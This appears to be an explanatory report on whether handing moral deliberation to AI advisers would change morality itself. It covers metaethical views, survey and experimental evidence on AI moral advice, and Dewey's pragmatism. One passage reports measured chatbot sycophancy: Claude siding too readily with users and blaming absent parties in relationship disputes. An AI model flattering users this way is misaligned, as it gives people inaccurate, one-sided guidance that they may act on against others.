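# Whether delegating moral deliberation to machines would change the nature of morality

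## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Moral deliberation is the weighing of reasons about what someone ought to do. People do it alone, as when deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and together, in families, hospital ethics committees and parliaments. It is one part of moral practice, which covers everything people do in living morally with one another: judging, advising, blaming, apologising, arguing, and making and revising norms. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it easy to hand some of the weighing to a machine. An AI system that people build or use to tell them what they ought to do, or to help them work it out, is called an artificial moral adviser.

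If many people delegate moral deliberation in this way, their conclusions about right and wrong may change. It is harder to say whether morality itself would change, because that depends on whether deliberating with other people is part of what morality is or a means to something else, such as correct answers or peace.

### Present use

Requests for personal advice are a small part of chatbot traffic, but many people make them. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that people asked what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of them, according to its report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sorted these guidance conversations into nine topics, one of which was ethics. The fourth-largest topic had 11% of them and ethics was smaller, so openly ethical questions made up well under 1% of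 the whole sample. That figure surely understates how often people seek moral advice, because each conversation got a single label, and a quarrel between sisters over who looks after their mother would probably be labelled as relationships. Polls that count people give larger numbers. In an Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults, 21% said they used chatbots for personal guidance, rising to 42% among Generation Z adults, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (November 2026). Ipsos had a similar headline figure in July 2025, in *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice*. Attitudes may be changing faster than habits. Among Latter-day Saints in the United States, acceptance of AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about 25% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins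 to AI?* (2026). None of these figures measures delegation, since people can ask for advice and then ignore it. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and a preprint, *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describes the evidence for delegation as uneven.

Developers now write moral guidance for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to create example texts and to rank the model's responses. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. A commentary in Lawfare interprets the document as Aristotelian virtue ethics, which starts from good character and judgement rather than from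 rules or calculations. A person who asks Claude whether to lie to a dying parent is therefore delegating partly to people at Anthropic, who helped shape the answer after some deliberation of their own.

### Three things that might change

Suppose the residents of a town start asking a chatbot about the ethics of eating meat, and after five years many more of them think that eating meat is wrong. Sermons, novels and documentaries have often changed people's moral conclusions in the same way, and few people would say that the nature of morality changed each time.

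Now suppose that the residents' opinions are exactly what they were before, but they have stopped arguing about meat over dinner, cannot say why they hold their view, and refer anyone who objects to the chatbot. Their practice of reaching conclusions has changed, but this is trivially true of any community that stops deliberating. It would take an argument to show that the residents now lack something a moral practice must have, rather than something pleasant or useful that moral practices have usually had.

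A more radical possibility is that delegating moral deliberation would change what makes moral claims true. If eating meat is wrong, something makes it wrong, perhaps a fact about animals or about what people could agree to. Discussions of AI and morality easily conflate these issues. For example, evidence that chatbots sway opinion is evidence about which conclusions people reach, and on its own it has no bearing on what makes those conclusions true.

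### Constitutive and instrumental

Something is instrumental if it helps produce or find a thing that could exist without it. A thermometer is instrumental because a room has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. Something is constitutive if it is part of what makes a thing what it is.

The philosopher John Searle's *Constitutive Rules* draws a contrast of this kind between two sorts of rule. Regulative rules regulate behaviour that already exists, while constitutive rules make new forms of behaviour possible. Table manners regulate eating, which people can do without them, but nobody could castle or give checkmate without the rules of chess. Searle builds an account of institutions on this contrast. A mountain's height is a brute fact, which needs no institution, whereas the fact that a slip of paper is a ten-pound note is institutional and depends on a system of constitutive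 rules. The contrast may lie between ways of describing an act rather than between kinds of rule, since "driving at eighty miles an hour" describes something a driver can do under any speed limit, while "hitting a home run" describes something nobody can do without baseball. Either reading is adequate for this report.

Suppose a polling firm's forecasts had matched every election result to the last vote for a century. Nobody would need to count ballots to find out who would win. But if a country cancelled its election and installed the firm's predicted winner, that person would not have been elected, because voting is part of what being elected consists in. If moral deliberation is like the thermometer, a better instrument can replace it and people lose at most some side benefits, but if it is like voting, no instrument can replace it, however accurate.

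The comparison with chess, which philosophers often use, needs care. The rules of chess fix how a bishop moves but not how a player chooses a move. Two people who relay the moves of two computers are still playing a legal game, even if it has lost most of its point. So anyone who holds that deliberation is constitutive of morality has to show that deliberation is more like the rule for bishops than like the player's thinking.

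It also matters whether deliberation is supposed to be constitutive of moral practice or of moral truth. Criticism among colleagues may well be part of what science is. If so, a tribe with an infallible oracle for physics would have the results of science without having science, though electrons would be the same either way. Similarly, someone can believe that deliberation is part of moral practice and that moral truth is entirely independent of it.

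### Four views of moral truth

Whether delegation could change what makes moral claims true depends on a dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Four positions matter here.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or agrees to. A realist will say that slavery was wrong even in societies where nobody with political influence objected to it.

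*Constructivism* is the view that the outcome of reasoning by some procedure, or from some standpoint, determines which moral claims are true. A constructivist might say that slavery is wrong because people reasoning on fair terms would reject any principle that allowed it. On this view, their rejection makes slavery wrong rather than revealing that it was already wrong.

*Expressivism* is the view that moral sentences primarily express attitudes, such as disapproval or commitment to a plan, rather than describe facts. On this view, someone who calls slavery wrong is expressing opposition to it, though many expressivists think the speaker can also properly call the claim true.

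*Relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some culture, group or person. On this view, "Slavery is wrong" can be true by one society's standards and false by another's, with no higher standard for deciding between them.

For a realist, delegation can change what people know about morality but not the moral truths themselves. A relativist can easily argue the opposite, because if a society adopts a machine's verdicts for long enough that they become its standards, what is morally true relative to that society has changed. But television could also change a society's standards, so this result has little to do with machines or deliberation.

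Constructivists divide over a detail that turns out to matter a great deal, namely whether the procedure is one that people must actually carry out. If moral truth depends on what people *would* agree to under ideal conditions, then a committee and a computer are both trying to work out the same hypothetical result, and the computer might be better at it. If it depends on what people really do agree to, the computer's output can no more stand in for the agreement than the perfect forecast could stand in for the vote. For expressivists the puzzle moves elsewhere. They do not begin from moral facts that a machine might alter, but they do owe an account of a person who repeats a machine's verdict that something is wrong while feeling no opposition to it at all. It is not obvious that such a person has made a moral judgement. (Pragmatists, who treat moral norms as working solutions to problems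 of living together, do not fit neatly under any of the four headings.)

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a machine do some or all of the weighing, and it comes in degrees. In *advice*, the machine offers considerations and the person judges. In *deference*, the person adopts the machine's verdict because it is the machine's verdict. In *automation*, the machine decides and no human judges the case.

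Some people already defer to machines on moral questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes groups of users who kept asking "am I wrong" or "do I owe her", accepted whatever characterisation the model gave, and then confronted or cut off relatives based on it. One user told the system "you're better at the moral math". These descriptions show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reaches the more qualified conclusion stated in its title.

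Some of what looks like deference may not be delegation. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. Anthropic used an automated grader to study its own chatbot, Claude, and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, often because Claude had heard one side of a quarrel and declared the other party at fault. The rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the rate of its predecessor on relationship questions. A man who argues with a chatbot until it blames his wife, and then acts on its answer, has delegated very little of his judgement. He is acting on his own opinion, which seems more authoritative now that the chatbot has agreed with it.

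Three degrees are too coarse for many real cases. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, including control over the knowledge on which the decision rests. A user can delegate little judgement and still have little control. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot for the considerations for and against telling a family how bad a prognosis is. This is advice, because she means to judge for herself. But if she knows little about such cases and can't tell what the list leaves out, her control is weak, and whoever or whatever compiled the list has already done part of the weighing. A senior doctor who asks for a verdict and follows it unless she spots a mistake delegates more judgement than the nurse. But she also keeps more control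 if she has the patient's file and the relevant guidelines open in front of her.

An official who signs whatever a system recommends has nearly automated the decision, although on paper a human made it. Mühlhoff's two case studies, automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts in public administration, concern this sort of arrangement. The design of the interface and the institution's own description of the process can hide how much judgement has moved to the system. Mühlhoff treats prompts, the written instructions that users give a model, as evidence of how the labour is divided between user and model.

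Mühlhoff also argues that defensible use must remain tool use, in which people keep control of the knowledge base, judge independently, and can justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication". That may be right, but it would not show that deliberation is constitutive of morality. Control might matter only because it helps prevent bad outcomes, just as pilots should be able to overrule the autopilot to prevent crashes, even though a plane can reach its destination without being flown by hand.

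### Two hospitals

An invented case will help keep these distinctions clear. Two hospitals expect an epidemic to leave them with too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for people who cannot. Both adopt the same rules, word for word. Priority goes to the patients most likely to survive to discharge. A disability counts against a patient only if it lowers that likelihood. Doctors review each case after a set number of days, and a lottery settles ties.

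In the committee hospital, a group of staff, former patients and members of the public spent months on the rules. They added the disability clause because a wheelchair user on the committee objected to an early draft, and they narrowly chose the lottery over first come, first served. In the machine hospital, the managers described the situation to an AI system, asked what the rules ought to be, and adopted its answer because the system had given it. This is deference, whereas it would have been advice if the managers had asked only for arguments and options and then decided for themselves. It would have been automation if the system had also assigned each ventilator, with no doctor judging the case. In the story, doctors at both hospitals apply the rules in the same way, and the same kinds of patient live and die.

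The *same-verdict comparison* generalises this to any two communities that reach identical moral verdicts, one by deliberating and the other by following a machine. The aim is to find what still differs between them. The comparison was devised for this discussion and is not a method from the literature. It removes accuracy from the argument because both communities reach the same verdicts. Much of the unease about moral machines is a reasonable worry that they will make mistakes, but that worry applies equally to weather forecasting. If something still seems amiss in the machine hospital once its rules are as good as its neighbour's, the unease must have some other source.

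The thought experiment has weaknesses. A reader who feels uncomfortable about the machine hospital may still be picturing it making mistakes, even though the case rules them out. It is also unclear how long the verdicts can stay identical. Next winter a new drug may change which patients survive, and the committee will have a record of objections and near-misses to work from, while the managers will have to ask the system again. We can stipulate that the rules match every winter, but each added stipulation makes the case less like a real hospital.

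Not every difference between the two hospitals matters here. The committee hospital has spent hundreds of hours in meetings, but that is plainly not a moral difference. Even if the machine hospital lacks something of real moral value, we need a further argument to show that its practice is no longer a moral one, or is a different kind of moral practice. People can lose a good thing that morality used to bring them without the nature of morality changing.

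## Deliberation as a means of finding moral answers

People often deliberate because they don't know what they ought to do and want to find out. If finding out is the whole purpose, choosing between a committee and a machine is like choosing between two thermometers. In full, the argument runs:

1. No moral claim is true because people have deliberated about it.
2. Moral deliberation is only an instrument for finding out which moral claims are true.
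3. A better instrument can replace a worse one, at the cost of side benefits at most.
4. A machine could be a better instrument than people's own deliberation.

It follows that delegating to such a machine would make people's moral conclusions more accurate, while delegating to a bad one would make them less accurate. Neither would change morality itself, just as a thermometer's accuracy doesn't affect the temperature of the room.

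The argument has some moral force. William Wilberforce first spoke against the slave trade in the House of Commons in 1789, and Parliament did not vote to abolish it until 1807. While members debated, British ships carried hundreds of thousands of people across the Atlantic. Anyone who could have had the right answer from a machine in 1789, and turned it down because debate is valuable, would have had a lot to answer for. (A machine might not have saved all eighteen years, since some members knew the answer and profited from ignoring it.)

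Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith to oppose deference to AI, but first presents the case for it fairly. The argument is that people care more about one identifiable victim than about many statistical ones, and they discount the future. In other fields, they correct for such failings by taking the "outside view", trusting base rates and expert assessments over their own hunches. If a machine reliably did better than people by the morally relevant measures, refusing to defer to it would start to look negligent.

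The claim that deliberation never makes moral claims true is weaker than moral realism, because constructivists who appeal to hypothetical agreement can accept it too. The claim that deliberation is *only* an instrument is much stronger, because someone could agree that deliberation finds moral answers and still think it does other things that belong to morality. A trial, for example, helps a court find out who committed a crime, but it also gives the accused a hearing. A perfect lie detector could identify the culprit without hearing anyone's defence.

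### Three ideal procedures

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including what the act is like for everyone it affects. He has no stake in the outcome and no feelings, such as jealousy, about particular people. He is also consistent, and in other respects a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because an observer who already knew which acts were right could not help to explain what rightness is. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers who met all these conditions might still react differently to the same act. If so, Firth's test does not always give a single answer.

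Firth used his observer to analyse moral language. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose building something like him. Their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would work from the user's own principles and values, which is why they call it "quasi-relativistic". They argue that it would respect and even enhance the user's autonomy, and help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose a woman thinks that she should not pay for cruelty to animals and that she should support local farms. The adviser might tell her that the nearest egg farm keeps its hens in cages and ask which principle matters more to her.

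An adviser of this kind takes in facts and the user's values and gives advice that fits those values. At best, its advice matches what the user would think after reflection, which may not be what is right. If it worked only from the values of a consistent racist, it would give him consistent racist advice. Designers could rule some values out, but then they would have to decide which ones. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) aims more directly at correcting people. It proposes using AI to reduce the ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement, and its test case is the allocation of donor kidneys.

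The most ambitious version is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He wanted a goal for a machine far more powerful than its makers. He uses "volition" to mean what someone would choose if they were better informed. If a man picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. The machine would start from the minds of living people and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on wishes that largely agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would therefore have little to act on unless people's wishes converged, and Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that they would.

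Yudkowsky's procedure forecasts what people would want if they had grown up further together, which presumably involves a great deal of arguing. It therefore keeps shared deliberation in a sense, but predicts how it would go instead of having people do it. An accurate forecast is good enough unless people have to take part for the outcome to count, as in an election.

None of these proposals requires moral realism. Firth ties rightness to a hypothetical reaction, and the other two procedures start from what people already value. A strict realist would regard each as at best a guide to moral truth. But on all three accounts, people can get the answer without discussing the question themselves.

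### How people rate machine advice

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared his advice with that of OpenAI's GPT-4 on twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

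Their pilot study recruited 100 people online, 69 MBA students and 18 experts (thirteen academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Nobody knew which advice came from the machine. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4's average was about a tenth of a point higher than Appiah's, well within the margin of error. Others saw both replies and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% among the online recruits, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students). Of the three groups, only the online recruits showed a statistically significant preference. The expert figure comes from eleven people, so it is weak evidence that experts prefer the machine, but it suggests that they did not find its advice obviously foolish.

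The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose AI in 27.4% of cases. The second group read replies from Appiah and GPT-4, labelled by source, and judged GPT-4's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third read the same replies without labels and judged GPT-4's more useful in 53.7% of cases. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. But they concede that some of the rise may be due to a change in the question, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is easier to isolate, because the second and third groups judged the same texts. On four dilemmas, people favoured AI less after reading its advice.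 These dilemmas were relatively unemotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had said plainly what to do while GPT-4 was more abstract.

One of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, has stopped reading the column. He explains in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026) that knowing he could ask ChatGPT took the fun out of it.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, got a stronger result with a later model, GPT-4o. They first had 501 American adults compare moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with explanations by other members of the public. The raters slightly preferred the model's. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally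 nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data could have included some of the columns, which may have helped it. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, found a similar pattern when 404 people compared ChatGPT with writers from ten advice columns.

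All of these studies measure how people judge advice when they read it once and do not have to live with the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a rater skimming a reply may miss the merit of something Appiah thought about for a long time. Style may also account for much of the advice's appeal. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and Meincke and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the advice's substance from that of its style in their ratings. Appiah's own explanation, which Terwiesch passed on to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the machine is persuasive and has found a "cultural average".

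There is more direct evidence that people accept moral advice for reasons unconnected with its quality. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, found that people accepted ChatGPT's advice no more readily with reasons than without them. The same was true when they believed the advice came from a human moral adviser. Asking people whom they trust does not solve the problem. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 participants in twelve countries generally trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust an AI less when it reasons in a utilitarian way, judging acts by their total effect on welfare. Such trust partly reflects whether the adviser shares the person's moral outlook.

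### Testing for moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a *Nature* paper by a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral *performance* (producing appropriate answers) from moral *competence* (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. The difference matters for the instrument argument because a machine that only imitates good answers will be unreliable wherever it has nothing good to imitate.

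The group wants tests that a model cannot pass by repeating answers from its training data. Testers would write unfamiliar cases, then vary the details and see whether the answers change when they should. A model's judgement of a man who deceives his wife should depend on whether he is hiding an affair or planning her surprise party, but not on whether he does it on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers would also change the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgement, an inconsistency that would count against a person's claim to moral expertise.

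May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The philosopher Seth Lazar is more impressed. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he distinguishes recognising and understanding moral reasons from being disposed to act on them, and thinks that models already recognise and understand them well in short written cases. He discusses MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models met roughly 60% to 70% of the criteria. Lazar's group objected that nobody knew what a human would score, so they had models write the criteria instead. The highest score on that task was 89%. The group also tests whether a model's judgements are consistent across cases, for instance whether it favours an option more often as the option gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test,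 and Lazar thinks they should do better.

Results like these are better evidence than popularity with readers. But Lazar asks whether a model's answers are *reasonable*, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range, and does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He admits that a thoroughgoing libertarian who built morality around selfish non-interference could count as reasonable. Reasonableness may be a sensible standard for a chatbot with millions of users who disagree with one another, but a defender of the instrument argument needs more, because a machine could pass every test of reasonableness and be no closer to the truth than the people who wrote the tests.

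### The problem of checking

Forecasters can compare a weather model's predictions with the next day's weather, but ethics has no equivalent check. If a man reports his brother's tax fraud on a chatbot's advice, he can later find out whether his brother went to prison and whether the family still speaks to him, but he can't find out in the same way whether he was right to report it. If he asks other people, he gets more moral judgements, which may be wrong for the same reasons as the chatbot's.

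The same difficulty arises with human experts, as Michael Cholbi discussed in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). People who need a moral expert are badly placed to recognise one, because they would already have to know which answers are good. With machines, the difficulty is greatest on the questions where they would be most useful. People can check a machine's answers to questions on which everyone agrees, such as whether to torture a child for fun, but nobody needs its help with those. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals to improve people morally with AI assume that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it.

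*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A utilitarian would say the advice had become more accurate, a defender of individual rights would disagree, and they have no measurement they both accept that could settle the matter.

The systems also learn from the judgements they are supposed to improve. MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors, is one example. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a single medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly duties such as respect for autonomy applied in various cases and saying which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that fitted all of the ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated what that ethicist would say.

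Language models learn from far more people, but that does not obviously correct shared mistakes. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. It would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a language model trained in 1789 on everything then in print in English would have learned from some texts that condemned the slave trade and many more that took it for granted. Parliament had recently passed a law to limit overcrowding on slave ships, and the average view at the time might well have been that the trade needed regulation rather than abolition.

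### What a realist can reply

Realists can argue, partly on statistical grounds, that a machine could do better than the people it learned from. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A machine that learned only the majority's view would then be much more reliable than any of the people it learned from. By the same reasoning, if each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. And if people share a prejudice, their judgements are not independent, so adding more of them helps much less. Taking the majority view removes mistakes that people make independently, but not shared ones such as the acceptance of slavery.

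A realist can also point out that people have built instruments more reliable than the senses they first checked them against. *Inventing Temperature* (Hasok Chang, 2004) describes how the first experimenters, who had no trusted thermometer to test others against, began with the sense of touch, made instruments that roughly agreed with it, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct it. In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. In ethics, people could similarly begin with judgements that hardly anyone doubts, look for principles that explain them, and use the principles to correct weaker judgements. Consistency gives a partial check, since a scale that gives two weights for one stone is faulty even if nobody knows what the stone weighs. By that standard, the models that changed their judgement when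 Oh and Demberg changed the labels were faulty too.

The comparison between moral theories and thermometers is encouraging but incomplete. Experimenters could reproduce the boiling of water in any laboratory, and good thermometers came to give closely matching readings between their fixed points. Moral theories that all condemn torturing children still give different answers about euthanasia and eating meat. The need for consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs a person should give up. A careful reasoner in 1789 could have read the golden rule alongside the memoir that Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, published that year, and concluded that the slave trade had to end. A slaveholder could have made his beliefs just as consistent by deciding that the golden rule did not apply to Africans.

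A realist might answer by proposing to train a model only on texts from before some moral change and test whether, when pressed to reason, it reached the conclusion that people later accepted. Success would be impressive, because the model could not have copied the answer from the majority. But researchers would be judging its conclusion by present-day moral judgements, and they have no later judgements against which to check its answers to questions that people argue about now.

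The realist's last reply is that human deliberation has no independent check either, so if the lack of one disqualifies the machine, it also disqualifies the hospital committee, Parliament and Appiah. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines have to prove themselves. But if neither can be checked, the realist cannot claim to know that the machine is better at finding moral truths, which was supposed to be the reason for delegating. The realist can still claim that if deliberation is only a way of finding moral truths, delegating it changes only how many of them people find. Higher scores for machines would not show that deliberation is only that. Someone who defers to a perfect machine may not understand why its answers are right, and the machine's accuracy cannot settle whether that is a moral loss or merely a missing side benefit.

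## Deliberation as shared inquiry, the pragmatist account

Pragmatists regard norms as solutions to practical problems, so they think people test a norm by living under it and noticing how things go. The man who reports his brother's tax fraud can find out what it did to his family, and pragmatists think this is the best evidence he could get about whether he was right. A realist will say it doesn't tell him that. If pragmatists are right, moral judgments can be checked after all, but the process is slow and depends on people who live with the results and can complain about them.

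Pragmatism began in the United States in the 1870s with Charles Sanders Peirce, who tied the meaning of a belief to the difference it makes in practice. John Dewey (1859–1952) gave the fullest pragmatist account of how moral inquiry works.

### From a failed habit to a revised aim

Dewey thought that people mostly act from habit and deliberate when a habit fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*. Before the epidemic, doctors at the committee hospital gave a ventilator to everyone who needed one. Once there are more such patients than ventilators, they can no longer follow that habit. They may feel uneasy or quarrel before anyone can say what is wrong. An AI system could detect some kinds of trouble before the doctors do. For instance, it might find in the records that patients with learning disabilities wait longer for intensive care. But for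 Dewey a problem is always a problem in something people are doing, so this pattern would matter because patients suffer from it and because the staff meant to treat them equally.

Next they have to work out what the problem is. The doctors may think they lack ventilators and then discover that they lack nurses trained to run them. The description of a problem largely determines what will count as a solution, and Dewey expected people to revise the description when solutions fail, as a doctor rethinks a diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work. Language models can produce rival descriptions quickly, but the managers of the machine hospital never asked for any. They asked what the rules should be, which assumes that the problem was a lack of rules.

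People deliberate by trying out possible actions in their heads. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey calls this "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing lines of action. It lets people consider an action without causing the harm that taking it might. Dewey insists that deliberation is nothing like adding up future pleasures and pains. A doctor who pictures herself telling a family that their father has lost a lottery feels dread or relief now, and that feeling moves her towards one option or another. What she pictures also depends on her character. Dewey says that a man engrossed in carrying out a scheme will hardly notice the pain it brings to others.

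A machine could help a great deal at this stage. It could run ten thousand simulated epidemics under each set of rules and describe, from the patient's point of view, cases that no doctor had thought of. Dewey's engrossed man might need that. *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* defends the political theorist Robert Goodin's idea of "deliberation within", in which one person imagines the positions of many others, and argues that it has all the virtues of Dewey's rehearsal. If one person can do this, a machine that can imagine more positions presumably could too. But a rehearsal can't include an objection that nobody in it thinks of. The other members of the committee had presumably tried to imagine what disabled patients would want, and it still took a wheelchair user to see what was wrong with their draft.

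Finally, people act and see what happens. Dewey thought the results test the end as well as the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who is heading for a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, and she has poor balance, so she decides she doesn't want to reach the lake that much. Similarly, suppose the hospital committee set out only to save as many patients as possible. After the first winter, it hears from bereaved families who accepted the rules but never said goodbye, because they had no warning that doctors were about to review the case. The members decide they care about how patients die as well as how many, and they add a few hours' notice before each withdrawal, even though another patient may be waiting. A good AI system might have raised the point beforehand, but it would have been predicting what people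 would come to care about, and they could confirm the prediction only by living through the winter.

This method does not favour committees as such. Managers who collected complaints every week, gave them to an AI system and changed the rules in response would be following Dewey more closely than a committee that wrote its rules and disbanded. For a pragmatist, two hospitals with identical rules hold the same hypothesis, and the important difference between them is how each will respond when that hypothesis starts to fail.

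### Custom and reflection

Dewey contrasted customary morality with reflective morality. In customary morality, people follow a precept because it is their group's precept, and praise and blame keep them to it. They may keep following it after its reason is gone, as when people avoid a food long after forgetting the disaster that made their ancestors avoid it. In reflective morality, people treat the precept as a hypothesis and ask how it works out for everyone it affects. Dewey did not want them to do this all the time. Habits save attention, and a doctor at four in the morning should apply the hospital's rules rather than reconsider them. He objected to precepts that nobody may question, because they keep people from learning better ways to live.

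A town that obeys a chatbot's verdicts because they come from the chatbot has a customary morality, even if each verdict rests on a long and careful argument. The town would become more reflective if it instead used the chatbot to raise awkward questions about its customs. Dewey also distrusted moral authorities, even well-meaning ones, because power isolates them from other people's needs. A chatbot with millions of users could still be isolated in this way, because it has only what they choose to type. In the machine hospital, it has only what the managers type, and nothing directly from the patients.

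Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Dewey's view was similar, but he denied that complete information is possible, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. This counts against any plan to compute humanity's final values, including coherent extrapolated volition. Dewey also thought that learning through living is part of a good life, so that wishing to skip to the end of inquiry is wishing to skip life itself. This objection is weaker, because it makes inquiry only one good among others. People held on a slave ship in 1789 would gladly have had Parliament recognize that the slave trade was wrong without first going through a long inquiry.

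### Whether experience can test a value

The standard objection to Dewey is that people can't learn which values to have from the consequences of acting on them. Suppose the hospital gives priority to patients likely to survive, predicts that more patients will survive, and turns out to be right. The result confirms its prediction but doesn't show that likely survivors ought to come first. A hospital that gave priority to the oldest patients could confirm just as easily that more old people survived. The bioethicist John Arras pressed this objection, arguing that people who act on a set of values will get the corresponding kind of society, but can't learn from the result whether to want it.

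Rydenfelt (2023), in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, replies that people can get exactly what they wanted and discover that it was not worth having, or not worth what they did to get it. That discovery is evidence about the value of the end. The observations behind it are partly emotional, and Rydenfelt uses Peirce's theory of signs to explain how a feeling can be a response to something in the world and lead to a true or false judgement. Such evidence is fallible because alcohol, medication, closeness to the people involved and existing moral opinions all affect what someone feels. A nurse's horror at withdrawing a ventilator, for example, may be evidence against the rule behind the decision, or it may come from exhaustion after six night shifts in a row. Inquirers have to allow for these influences, as astronomers allow for distortion by the atmosphere.

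The reply explains how experience can count against an end, but it doesn't settle what to do when experiences conflict. The family of a patient who won the lottery will be relieved, while the family of one who lost may be bitter for years. Agreement among the people deliberating won't settle it either, since Rydenfelt holds that inquiry can continue after a consensus. The people who agreed may not have tried their policy yet, or may be wrong about how it works out.

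Peirce thought that a true opinion is one that inquirers would settle on if they pursued the question far enough. Cheryl Misak applies a version of this to ethics in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). On her account, a true belief would stand up to all the evidence and argument that anyone could bring against it, and the evidence includes what people go through when others humiliate or exploit them. Anyone who sincerely claims to believe something is committed to having it tested against that evidence. People who dismiss the experience of a whole group are therefore bad inquirers as well as unjust, much like chemists who throw away every result from one laboratory. Misak directs her argument against Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party and rejected this kind of inquiry with people outside the group.

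Misak's view does not require the inquirer to be human. On this view, if an AI system gathered testimony more widely than any committee could, and formed a moral belief that stood up to everything anyone later experienced, the belief would be true. The system could not, however, declare the inquiry finished, because its training data contain a vast amount of recorded experience but not people's reactions to living under a rule that nobody has tried.

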